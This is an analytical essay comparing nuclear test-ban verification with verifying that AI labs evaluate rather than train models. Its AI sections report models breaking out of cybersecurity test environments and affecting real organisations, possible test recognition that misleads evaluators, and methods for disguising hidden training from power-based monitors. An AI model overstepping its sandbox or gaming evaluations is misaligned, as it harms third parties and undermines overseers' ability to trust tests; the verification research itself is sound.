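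If Wright did mean subcritical experiments, Trump had ordered something the United States had been doing since 1997. But Trump told CBS that Russia and China were secretly testing and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't test. Testing on an equal basis with them would then mean doing the kind of test that American officials accuse them of. Trump did not say whether he wanted to explode warheads.

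His officials were apparently worried too. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* reported that Wright, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams and national laboratory officials planned to talk him out of resuming nuclear explosions.

China rejected Trump's accusation. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said China supported the CTBT and was keeping its promise not to test, according to CGTN's *China rejects Trump claim it is secretly testing nuclear weapons* (2025). She offered no measurements to support this.

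The NNSA could have used its own experiments to show what Wright meant. Officials at the Nevada site had told the trade journal Exchange Monitor that the next one was due in April 2025. When the journal asked whether it had happened, two years after Hruby had talked about live video, the agency's acting head at the time did not comment.

### Accusations and proposals in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test the next day, as Amna Nawaz noted when introducing Schifrin's PBS report *U.S. restarts nuclear diplomacy with Iran amid escalating threats*.

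Later that month, an American delegation in Geneva met Russian officials on a Monday and was due to meet Chinese officials the next day. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) described the meetings as part of an attempt to begin new arms control talks. Mao responded to another American accusation at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference that Wednesday, 25 February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, had said that China had conducted explosive tests and that the United States would return to testing "on an equal basis". Mao called the charge "entirely groundless".

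On 29 April, Yeaw told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that earlier in the year the United States had given Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear-weapon states "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Davenport's diplomatic sources could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal. The United States has not published any such proposal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included radiation detectors at subcritical experiments.

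On his way home from Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) had predicted that China would not discuss the size of its forces, and suggested that the two countries could instead share their assessments of the threat from new weapons.

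Russia was becoming more worried about American intentions. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that on 24 September the Foreign Ministry said it was especially alarmed by American statements about starting preparations for nuclear tests, which it called a threat to the moratorium. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia did not intend to resume testing but would respond if the United States or another country did. He said the Americans had given no evidence for their accusations against Russia and China because none could exist.

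Ulyanov flatly denies the American claim, and the evidence for it is secret, so the argument cannot progress. Measurements at future experiments would give the two governments some evidence that both could examine, though they would not settle what happened in past experiments.

### The reported talks on site visits

*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN article by Atwood and Winkie dated 6 October 2026, described the first sign of progress since Hruby's speech. According to people familiar with the talks, American and Chinese officials had spent several months discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities.

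China raised the idea first, in meetings with American officials earlier in the year, as CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) also reported. By October, Atwood and Winkie wrote, the Trump administration was pushing for the visits.

The officials had discussed the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, but the accounts do not name any of the laboratories. The accounts differ on how far the officials had got in discussing test sites. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) wrote that the two sides had discussed mutual visits to them, while the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) wrote only that the United States was willing to discuss such visits. China may therefore have proposed laboratory visits without agreeing to consider Lop Nur.

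The talks were at an early stage. Officials had mostly raised the subject informally, around meetings of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the Americans planned to continue the talks in the coming months. An American official said Trump and Xi had not discussed the subject when they met in September. Reuters could not confirm the story.

On 9 October a journalist from Agence France-Presse asked Mao whether China could confirm the report and whether it was open to such visits. "The relevant report is not true," she replied, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of the press conference. She did not say which part was untrue or answer the second question.

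CNN's sources may have been wrong, or they may have mistaken a passing remark for a proposal. China may also have raised the idea and then denied it because the story had become public, or because it did not want to appear to have made an offer under American pressure. The reported details are specific enough to take seriously, but they come from unnamed people, and the only government to respond on the record has rejected them. No visit appears to have been announced by early December.

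The report, which may not be accurate, did not mention subcritical experiments or radiation detectors. A laboratory tour would be closer to the visits of the 1990s than to Hruby's second idea. It could still be useful in China's case, because the Chinese hydronuclear experiment of 1993 took place at an institute in Sichuan. If the tours included such institutes, Americans might see buildings that inspectors at Lop Nur would not.

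In March 2026, China took ambassadors and disarmament officials from nearly 20 countries to the disused "816" nuclear facility in Chongqing, according to Guancha. A tour of a retired site reveals very little about current weapons work.

### Explanations for the stall

Russia's demand for American ratification is the only condition that either government has stated clearly, and it accounts for Russia's refusal before 2023. It explains China's behaviour less well, and both governments have made exceptions when a visit suited them. Chinese officials received American weapon scientists in 1990, before the CTBT existed, and reportedly proposed visits in 2026, although ratification was as unlikely as ever. Russia let the head of the treaty organisation fly over Novaya Zemlya in 2003, four years after the Senate rejected the treaty.

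Protecting warhead secrets is a better reason to refuse certain measurements than to refuse to talk. A fast radiation detector could reveal how far the plutonium compressed. But the NNSA has many secrets of its own to protect, and it still thought mutual measurements were possible. Russian or Chinese officials could have asked for a slower detector, or for an inspection of the vessel that gave only a yes-or-no result. China may value secrecy more because its arsenal is smaller, but it could have discussed the methods without agreeing to use them.

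Hruby wanted visitors to confirm that an experiment was "consistent with the CTBT", which assumes that everyone agrees on what the treaty bans. Russia's chief negotiator once said that permitted explosive experiments had to be purely chemical. A Russian detector beside one of the planned American experiments would record the effects of about 10 billion fissions, and Russia could then publicly accuse the United States of breaking the ban. Russia did not take up an offer that might have given it such evidence, which suggests that the disagreement probably did not prevent the two countries from starting, although it would cause trouble once measurements began.

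De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggested that if Russia and China do conduct slightly supercritical tests, they may be avoiding the cost of instruments like America's. Mutual measurements would then force them to stop or be caught, giving them a motive to refuse detectors. This would explain their silence well, but it assumes that they are guilty, and there is no public evidence that it is true. Funk's presentation also suggests that both countries' laboratories already have good X-ray equipment.

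A country that had obeyed the ban might stay silent too. A good result would show only that one experiment, chosen in advance, had complied, while the American accusations concern past tests. A bad result, perhaps from an accident or a faulty detector, would seem to confirm the accusations. The country would also have to reveal some information about its laboratory and admit that foreigners were entitled to check its word. A guilty government would have even stronger reasons to refuse, so silence is poor evidence of whether a country has obeyed the ban.

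The United States behaved similarly in 1997, when it was starting a new series of experiments in a tunnel built for hydronuclear tests. Its Energy Department had not agreed to release data that might reassure others. By 2023 the United States was accusing Russia of cheating and had become much more interested in measurements. The country under suspicion has to give up more information, and its accuser can expect to learn more. China's reported proposal of 2026 would be an exception, because it came in the same year as the American accusation against China. But a host can control a laboratory tour much more easily than a radiation measurement, and Chinese scientists would see American laboratories in return.

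The 1988 measurements helped Washington and Moscow ratify the 1974 treaty, but Hruby had no similar reward to offer. She acknowledged in the same speech that barriers to American ratification of the CTBT remained. The United States could have promised to withdraw or reconsider its accusations if the measurements went well, but she did not suggest this.

Vague offers made the problem worse. The two governments took about five months to turn the decision of December 1987 into an agreement with 105 pages of rules. More than three years after Hruby's speech, nobody has published even a draft agreement for subcritical experiments. The vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because an interested government could have asked for details. But it left an official in Moscow or Beijing who liked the idea with no document to show colleagues worried about secrets.

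Political hostility partly explains the timing. Russia would have found it awkward to invite American nuclear scientists to a military site during the war in Ukraine. China has already stopped one set of nuclear talks over Taiwan, and the same could happen to site visits. In May 2026 a package of missile interceptors and other arms for Taiwan, worth up to $14 billion, was waiting for Trump's signature, and he called it "a very good negotiating chip". But in 1997, when relations between Washington and Moscow were much better, the Energy Department had not agreed to share its data. Better relations would make an agreement easier, but would not give the suspected country a reason to want one.

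The offers seem to have stalled mainly because the country under suspicion had little to gain. That explanation fits American behaviour in 1997 as well as Russian and Chinese behaviour in 2023. The United States could change this by telling Russia or China privately what result would satisfy it and what it would say in public afterwards. It could also let foreign observers attend an American experiment first, which would meet at least part of China's old demand.

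### The case made by American opponents of the treaty

American opponents of the CTBT have long argued that nobody can verify a ban on very small tests, and they can make the same argument against mutual observation. Visitors would see only the experiments that the host chose to show them, and even in those experiments a detector could miss a very small violation, as Jones and von Hippel themselves accepted.

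Opponents could add that clean measurements would be misleading. After several of them, supporters of the treaty might say that Russia was complying, although the measurements covered only a few experiments. If the United States then kept strictly to zero yield while Russia tested secretly, it would be in the position Paul Robinson warned the Senate about.

They are right that observation cannot prove that a country conducts no banned tests. But the United States already has to judge Russian and Chinese compliance, and it now does so without any measurements from inside their tunnels. A detector that could find a violation of a gram or more would make it riskier to use a declared experiment as cover for a banned one. The host would have to move the banned work elsewhere, where satellites or informants might notice it, or keep the yield so small that the test would be less useful.

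Robinson's warning also covered tests of many tons, whereas detectors in the chamber could find yields of about a gram. The 2012 American review saw no significant advantage in tests below a million times that yield. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues go further and call the suspected Russian and Chinese violations inconsequential. Opponents who disagree, and believe that small tests matter, have more reason than anyone to want American detectors in Russian tunnels.

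Mutual observation does not commit the Senate to ratifying anything, though some opponents may object less to the measurements than to the treaty that might follow. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty unanimously in 1990, two years after American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk. Measurements at subcritical experiments could give senators similar experience to consider before they vote on the CTBT, but Russia's old condition would put the vote before the measurements.

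## Announcements and outside observers in AI evaluation work

Rival governments would face a similar problem in AI if they agreed to stop developing more capable models but let each other keep evaluating existing ones, which means running and probing them to learn what they can do or how they behave. Researchers have drafted such an agreement, but no government has adopted it. AI companies already do something similar to publishing notices and hosting visitors.

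### What would count as evaluation

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards AI far smarter than people, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the training of AI models and ban some research. It defines 20 terms but not "evaluation", so readers have to infer its meaning from the definition of training, much as parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) have to infer what a "nuclear explosion" is.

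Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises these weights, including a short round of extra training on a finished model. They do not count prompting, which means giving a model instructions, because it does not change the weights. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and set stricter rules for training that uses more of them.

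| Activity | Do the weights change? | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an existing model questions or tasks | No | Allowed, but all except small groups of chips must be in monitored facilities |
| Extra training with less than 10²² FLOP | Yes | Allowed without approval |
| Extra training of an older model with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Yes | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Extra training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Yes | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |

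The technical body could make exceptions for "safety evaluations", even for training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new models. The United States or China could veto these exceptions. Honest evaluators would sometimes need one. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen model, for example, they might have to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But a laboratory could also use an exception to improve a model and call the work a test.

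Even prompting is a grey area. The draft's article on research restricts better training methods, which would not include prompting. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban should also cover advances in inference, the running of a finished model. They want the technical body to watch for new prompts that make an old model perform much better. An evaluator who found such a prompt would have learned how to improve the model's performance without changing the model.

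A rival could also be suspicious because an evaluation laboratory needs much the same staff, chips and models as a development laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes among "high-risk organizations" those whose legitimate work resembles restricted research, a description that would fit most evaluation laboratories. An automatically scored programming problem used to test a finished model can also be used to train its successor, and transcripts of good answers can become training data.

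### The notices that companies already publish

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran and the results. Some also publish broader assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from the company's models was unlikely and described how the company monitors its own staff's use of them. It also disclosed a model, called Model 2, that the company did not plan to release. Without that disclosure, a foreign government might have had no way to learn of the model except through spies.

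The company also included bad news. For eleven months, until April 2026, it had not applied its filters against help with biological weapons to contractors' conversations with its models. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Companies also disclose incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

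Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that that search was incomplete. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when they noticed a set they had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The omission resembles the NNSA's failure to count the Thermos experiments, but Anthropic found its omission while preparing for an outside observer.

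Incident notices could be especially important between rival states. If a model breaks into a computer system, the system's owner sees an attack and cannot tell that it began as a permitted test. If the system belonged to a foreign ministry, that government might retaliate before the company running the test had finished searching its transcripts.

### What outside evaluators could see

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. The companies used simulated scenarios to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint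 alignment tests* (2025) reported that none seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did best, while the other three OpenAI models more readily helped with misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside programs use a model, and relaxed some safety filters. Testers with this kind of access can send prompts and read the answers, but they cannot see a model's weights or training data, or what else the other company is developing. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access after a dispute over terms of use, according to a Techzine passage in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The companies had equal access, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988, but they tested only models that were already public.

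Governments have also run joint tests, mostly with other friendly governments. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B for a new international network of institutes. China was not a founding member. Meta had published the model's weights, so each institute could run its own copy and no visits were needed. The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

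The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models with their safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August, and in October Anthropic published its own investigation alongside an independent report. As an outside tester, AISI found behaviour that Anthropic then had to explain, but AISI's own set-up had helped to cause the harm.

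METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give the clearest comparison between public and private evidence. For one review, METR (2026) used a version of a sabotage risk report that included five passages missing from the public text. METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

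METR's staff read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

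A reader of the public report alone would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers could correct this without publishing the examples by saying whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered confidence in it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers relied only on the internal report, so they could not check it against the company's other records.

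Although METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November, it could publish much less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material.

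METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this because they cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

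### Trusting a chosen evaluator and trusting a hostile state

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

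Critics doubt that this makes METR independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published disagreements are evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But they do not resolve the concern about authority, because an evaluator that depends on its host for access can lose that access if it disagrees too often.

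A more basic problem is that a rival state such as China would have little reason to accept the word of an American nonprofit invited by an American company, however honest the nonprofit was. In 1988 the Soviet Union sent its own scientists to Nevada, and would not have settled for a report from scientists the Americans had chosen.

The host would also find a hostile observer much harder to accept. Anthropic can let METR read sensitive documents because it can redact what METR publishes, and because METR does not build competing models. Redaction would not stop a Chinese government observer from telling Beijing what they had seen. American courts could punish an American evaluator for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but could do little about an observer who had gone home. The host would therefore have to limit what the observer saw, which would weaken the observer's evidence.

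One compromise is a neutral inspector. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Competitors can evidently admit the same evaluator even when they would not admit each other's staff. All four companies are American, however, and the United States and China would have to find an organisation that both trusted. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that both the requesting country and the inspected country must approve the inspectors who visit suspicious sites.

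### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have published few details. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that after a summit in Washington in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

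Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

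As reported, none of these steps requires either government to announce an evaluation, share its results or admit an observer. But if an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, American officials could use the incident channel to tell China within hours and offer the transcripts later.

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which could make notices harder to understand. Scher and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government that announced a test of "super intelligence" might mean that kind of AI or an ordinary chatbot. Russia's use of the word "hydrodynamic" caused the same kind of confusion about its nuclear experiments.

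Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly proposed sending observers to the other's AI laboratories, but Scher and colleagues have proposed it. Under their draft, American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The two countries would also interview each other's researchers, and officials from the researcher's own country could supervise.

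The treaty's technical body could test new models itself, but neither country would get access to models it had not trained unless the owner agreed. Officials might learn which tests the body had run and receive a summary of the results. This would protect the models better than a visit by a rival's testers, but each government would have to trust the technical body's staff.

Scher and colleagues also describe smaller steps that could come before a treaty. The two countries could begin with limited declarations about chips and research, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. These reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. The countries would also announce large training runs and deployments in advance. The list does not include notices of evaluations, which would be needed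 if evaluation were the main activity still permitted.

### What a useful notice would state

A rival would mainly want to know which model the evaluators tested and why, how much compute they used, and whether the weights changed. The incidents of 2026 suggest it would also want to know what safeguards were in place and whether the model had internet access.

| Item | What the notice would state | What a rival could check |
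|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and whether it is public | Its behaviour, if the rival can run or query it |
| Purpose | The abilities or behaviour under test | Whether any published tasks fit the purpose, but not what the laboratory does with the results |
| Computing used | Total operations, dates and data centre | Little from a distance beyond the site's existence and general activity |
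| Changes to the weights | Amount of extra training, and what happened to the altered copies | Almost nothing without access to the host's machines |
| Safeguards and internet access | Which filters were off, and whether the model could reach outside systems | Any traces the model left on other people's systems |

Even a rough computing figure would be useful. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, it reads or writes. Suppose evaluators ran a model with 100 billion weights 43 times, as often as AISI ran Mythos 5, and each run used a million tokens. The total would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for training. If the notice for such a test reported 10²³ operations, the rival would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

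Companies may not want to publish that figure. Anthropic names computing and training information as examples of what it keeps private for commercial reasons. The host could give an upper limit instead, such as "less than 10²⁰ operations", as the NNSA could for fissions. That would reveal less about the model's size and the number of runs.

The most important item in the notice is whether the weights changed, and it is one of the hardest to check. A laboratory could truthfully report that a test left a model unchanged, then train another model on the transcripts. The notice should also state whether the laboratory will use the results for training. A rival could not verify that statement from a distance, but a former employee could reveal that it was false.

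Tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest to check. If a Chinese laboratory announced a test of an open-weight Chinese model and published the tasks, American evaluators could repeat the test on their own computers. They could check whether the reported results were plausible, but not whether the laboratory had also tested other models.

The timing of a notice would matter most for cybersecurity tests. A government notified the day before would be less likely to mistake a stray model's activity for an attack. The government might also be tempted to watch the test, so the host could announce the date but leave out the network addresses.

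### Habits, leaks and false assurance

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that it can improve with practice. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. The terms of access also changed within months. Anthropic could veto publication of the misalignment review. For the November assessment, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

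Regular exchanges would also give officials and researchers someone to call. AISI and Anthropic already had a working relationship when Mythos 5 left its test environment, but the United States and China would have to investigate a similar incident through a channel they only agreed to create in September.

Disclosure can also spread capabilities. An account of how evaluators got a model to perform a difficult task may help a rival do the same with its own model. Even the result alone can help, because a laboratory that learns a task is possible may invest more in it. This risk is greater than with nuclear experiments, where announcing that one took place reveals almost nothing about how to build a warhead. Incident reports and lists of disabled safeguards are safer to share than prompts, training methods or detailed scores.

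False assurance is harder to avoid, because an honest evaluator can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers published the exchange with OpenAI, they described the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature". In its August risk report, the company lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could mislead both the host and the observer. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because plutonium behaves the same whether or not it is being measured.

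Observers can reduce the danger by reporting what they were not allowed to see or publish, as METR did. A rival's observers should have the same right, even if the host keeps the details secret. The two governments could start with a less sensitive step than a visit. Each could test an open-weight model from the other country, and they could then compare results. Neither would have to admit the other's staff, and they would find out whether their evaluators could agree on what a test measured.

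## Measuring whether AI work is evaluation or development

It is hard to check from a distance whether a laboratory has changed a model's weights. An inspector inside the data centre could learn more, but would still mostly measure electricity use, data traffic and the number of chips. These measurements give a fair idea of how much computing took place and a rougher idea of what kind.

### Two operations or six

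Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, as the token passes forward through the network.

Training starts with the same forward pass. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The two passes together take about 6 operations per weight per token. The program then updates the weights, which adds little to the total because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens.

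Some models use only part of their weights for each token. If N is the number of active weights and D the number of tokens, the totals are approximately:

Evaluation: 2 × N × D

Training: 6 × N × D

Suppose a model has 2 × 10¹¹ active weights. Training it on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 9,000 times as many as the 4 × 10²¹ needed for an evaluation of 10¹⁰ tokens. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand chips could finish the evaluation in under three hours. The training would take them almost three years, so nobody could pass off the whole training run as one evaluation.

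But most of that gap comes from the number of tokens. For the same number of tokens, training takes only three times as much computing as evaluation, so a small amount of training could easily go unnoticed within a large evaluation.

### Where evaluation and development overlap

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts can be identical to an evaluation, with the same tasks and scoring. They become part of development only when someone trains a model on them, which may happen weeks later and in another building.

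Evaluators may also fine-tune a copy of a model (give it a short round of extra training), for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The table compares these activities for the same model.

| Activity | Tokens run | Tokens trained on | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | – | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning on every answer | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10²² |
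| Reinforcement learning on one answer in ten | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Large evaluation | 10¹⁰ | none | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning by an evaluator | – | 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

A laboratory that trained on one answer in ten would use only 30 percent more computing than an evaluator who only asked the same questions. It would also stay below 10²² operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. The evaluator's fine-tuning changes the weights but takes only 3 percent as much computing as the large evaluation.

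Evaluation can also help development even if no training happens at the time. If developers learn from a test that their model is bad at geometry, they can collect more geometry problems for the next model, and no instrument in the data centre would detect that decision.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar mismatch, because the debris in a vessel shows the yield while the American standard concerns criticality. In AI, total computing is easier to measure than whether the weights changed, and neither shows directly whether the work made a model more capable. A very large total would still be informative, because 10²⁵ operations would be hard to explain as evaluation, but 10²² could be either evaluation or development.

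### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, contains the fullest plan for such inspections. Inspectors would have to confirm that the host did the work it declared, that the rules allowed that work, that nothing else ran on the declared chips, and that the host had no large stock of undeclared chips. A host that wanted to cheat would break whichever of these conditions the inspectors were worst at checking.

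The plan covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. The evaluation in the example would take only hours, as would a similar amount of reinforcement learning. The methods are therefore better suited to detecting a full-scale training run disguised as evaluation than to monitoring what evaluators do with a few chips.

### Adding up the computing

The host could keep a record of every job, including the model, the number of tokens, the chips and the time. Inspectors would add up the jobs and compare the total with the work the chips had actually done. Measuring that work independently is difficult because a chip can be switched on all day and do very little. According to Baker and colleagues, a job can use anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's capacity.

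A power meter can leave room for hidden work, even though every operation uses energy and the host cannot forge a meter that the inspectors control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this approach on Nvidia A100 chips. Even with the number format fixed, the same declared work could take anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Inspectors have to allow for the top of that range because an honest host might be there. A dishonest host could therefore arrange for its declared work to be at the bottom and use the remaining energy for hidden work, which takes as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation in a less precise format.

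In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden computing of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The researchers constructed an actual schedule that hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. With the tightest extra conditions, including letting inspectors re-run the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

That is a big improvement, but 5.9 percent of a large data centre's computation is still a lot. If the data centre could perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a few months, its operators could hide about 2 × 10²⁴ of them, twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training new models.

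### Recognising training from its power use

The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A program trained on these recordings could separate training, ordinary running and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory and its power use briefly dips.

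The most successful disguise used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Combining it with decoy inference (running the model normally) cut the detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent. A rule designed specifically to detect the dip in power raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

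The chips' own sensors give similar information without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, using readings taken once a second from nine types of chip. The rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent against new disguises designed by someone who had studied the detector. The detector also mistook about 3 percent of the half-minute samples of other work for training. At that rate, a chip used only for honest evaluation would set off almost 90 false alarms a day, unless inspectors waited for several positive samples in a row. The method also depends on tamper-proof readings, because otherwise the host could replay old ones.

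A single power meter for the whole building would be much less intrusive. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on simulated data, a detector using this rhythm caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, but the detector still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to train the model equally well.

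The researchers warn that running a model in bulk, for example in a large evaluation, may produce the same kind of rhythm as training. This detector could therefore wrongly flag a laboratory that kept to the rules.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything else sets off an alarm. On one chip running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The detector also reacted when the chip did all the calculations for training but discarded every weight update, so the model never changed.

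The recordings of permitted work have to be complete and contain only permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the model reading prompts, the detector treated all prompt-reading as suspicious. When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would need to watch the host make the recordings. They might have to do this often at an evaluation laboratory, where staff keep changing the models and the tasks.

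All these detectors would classify evaluation as running a model, so they could not distinguish a safety test from a commercial chatbot or from the first stage of reinforcement learning.

### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors could check that the host ran the evaluation it declared by repeating some of it. The host would first commit to a complete record of the model, the prompts and the answers. The inspectors would then pick prompts at random, run the model on them and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If 1 percent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record.

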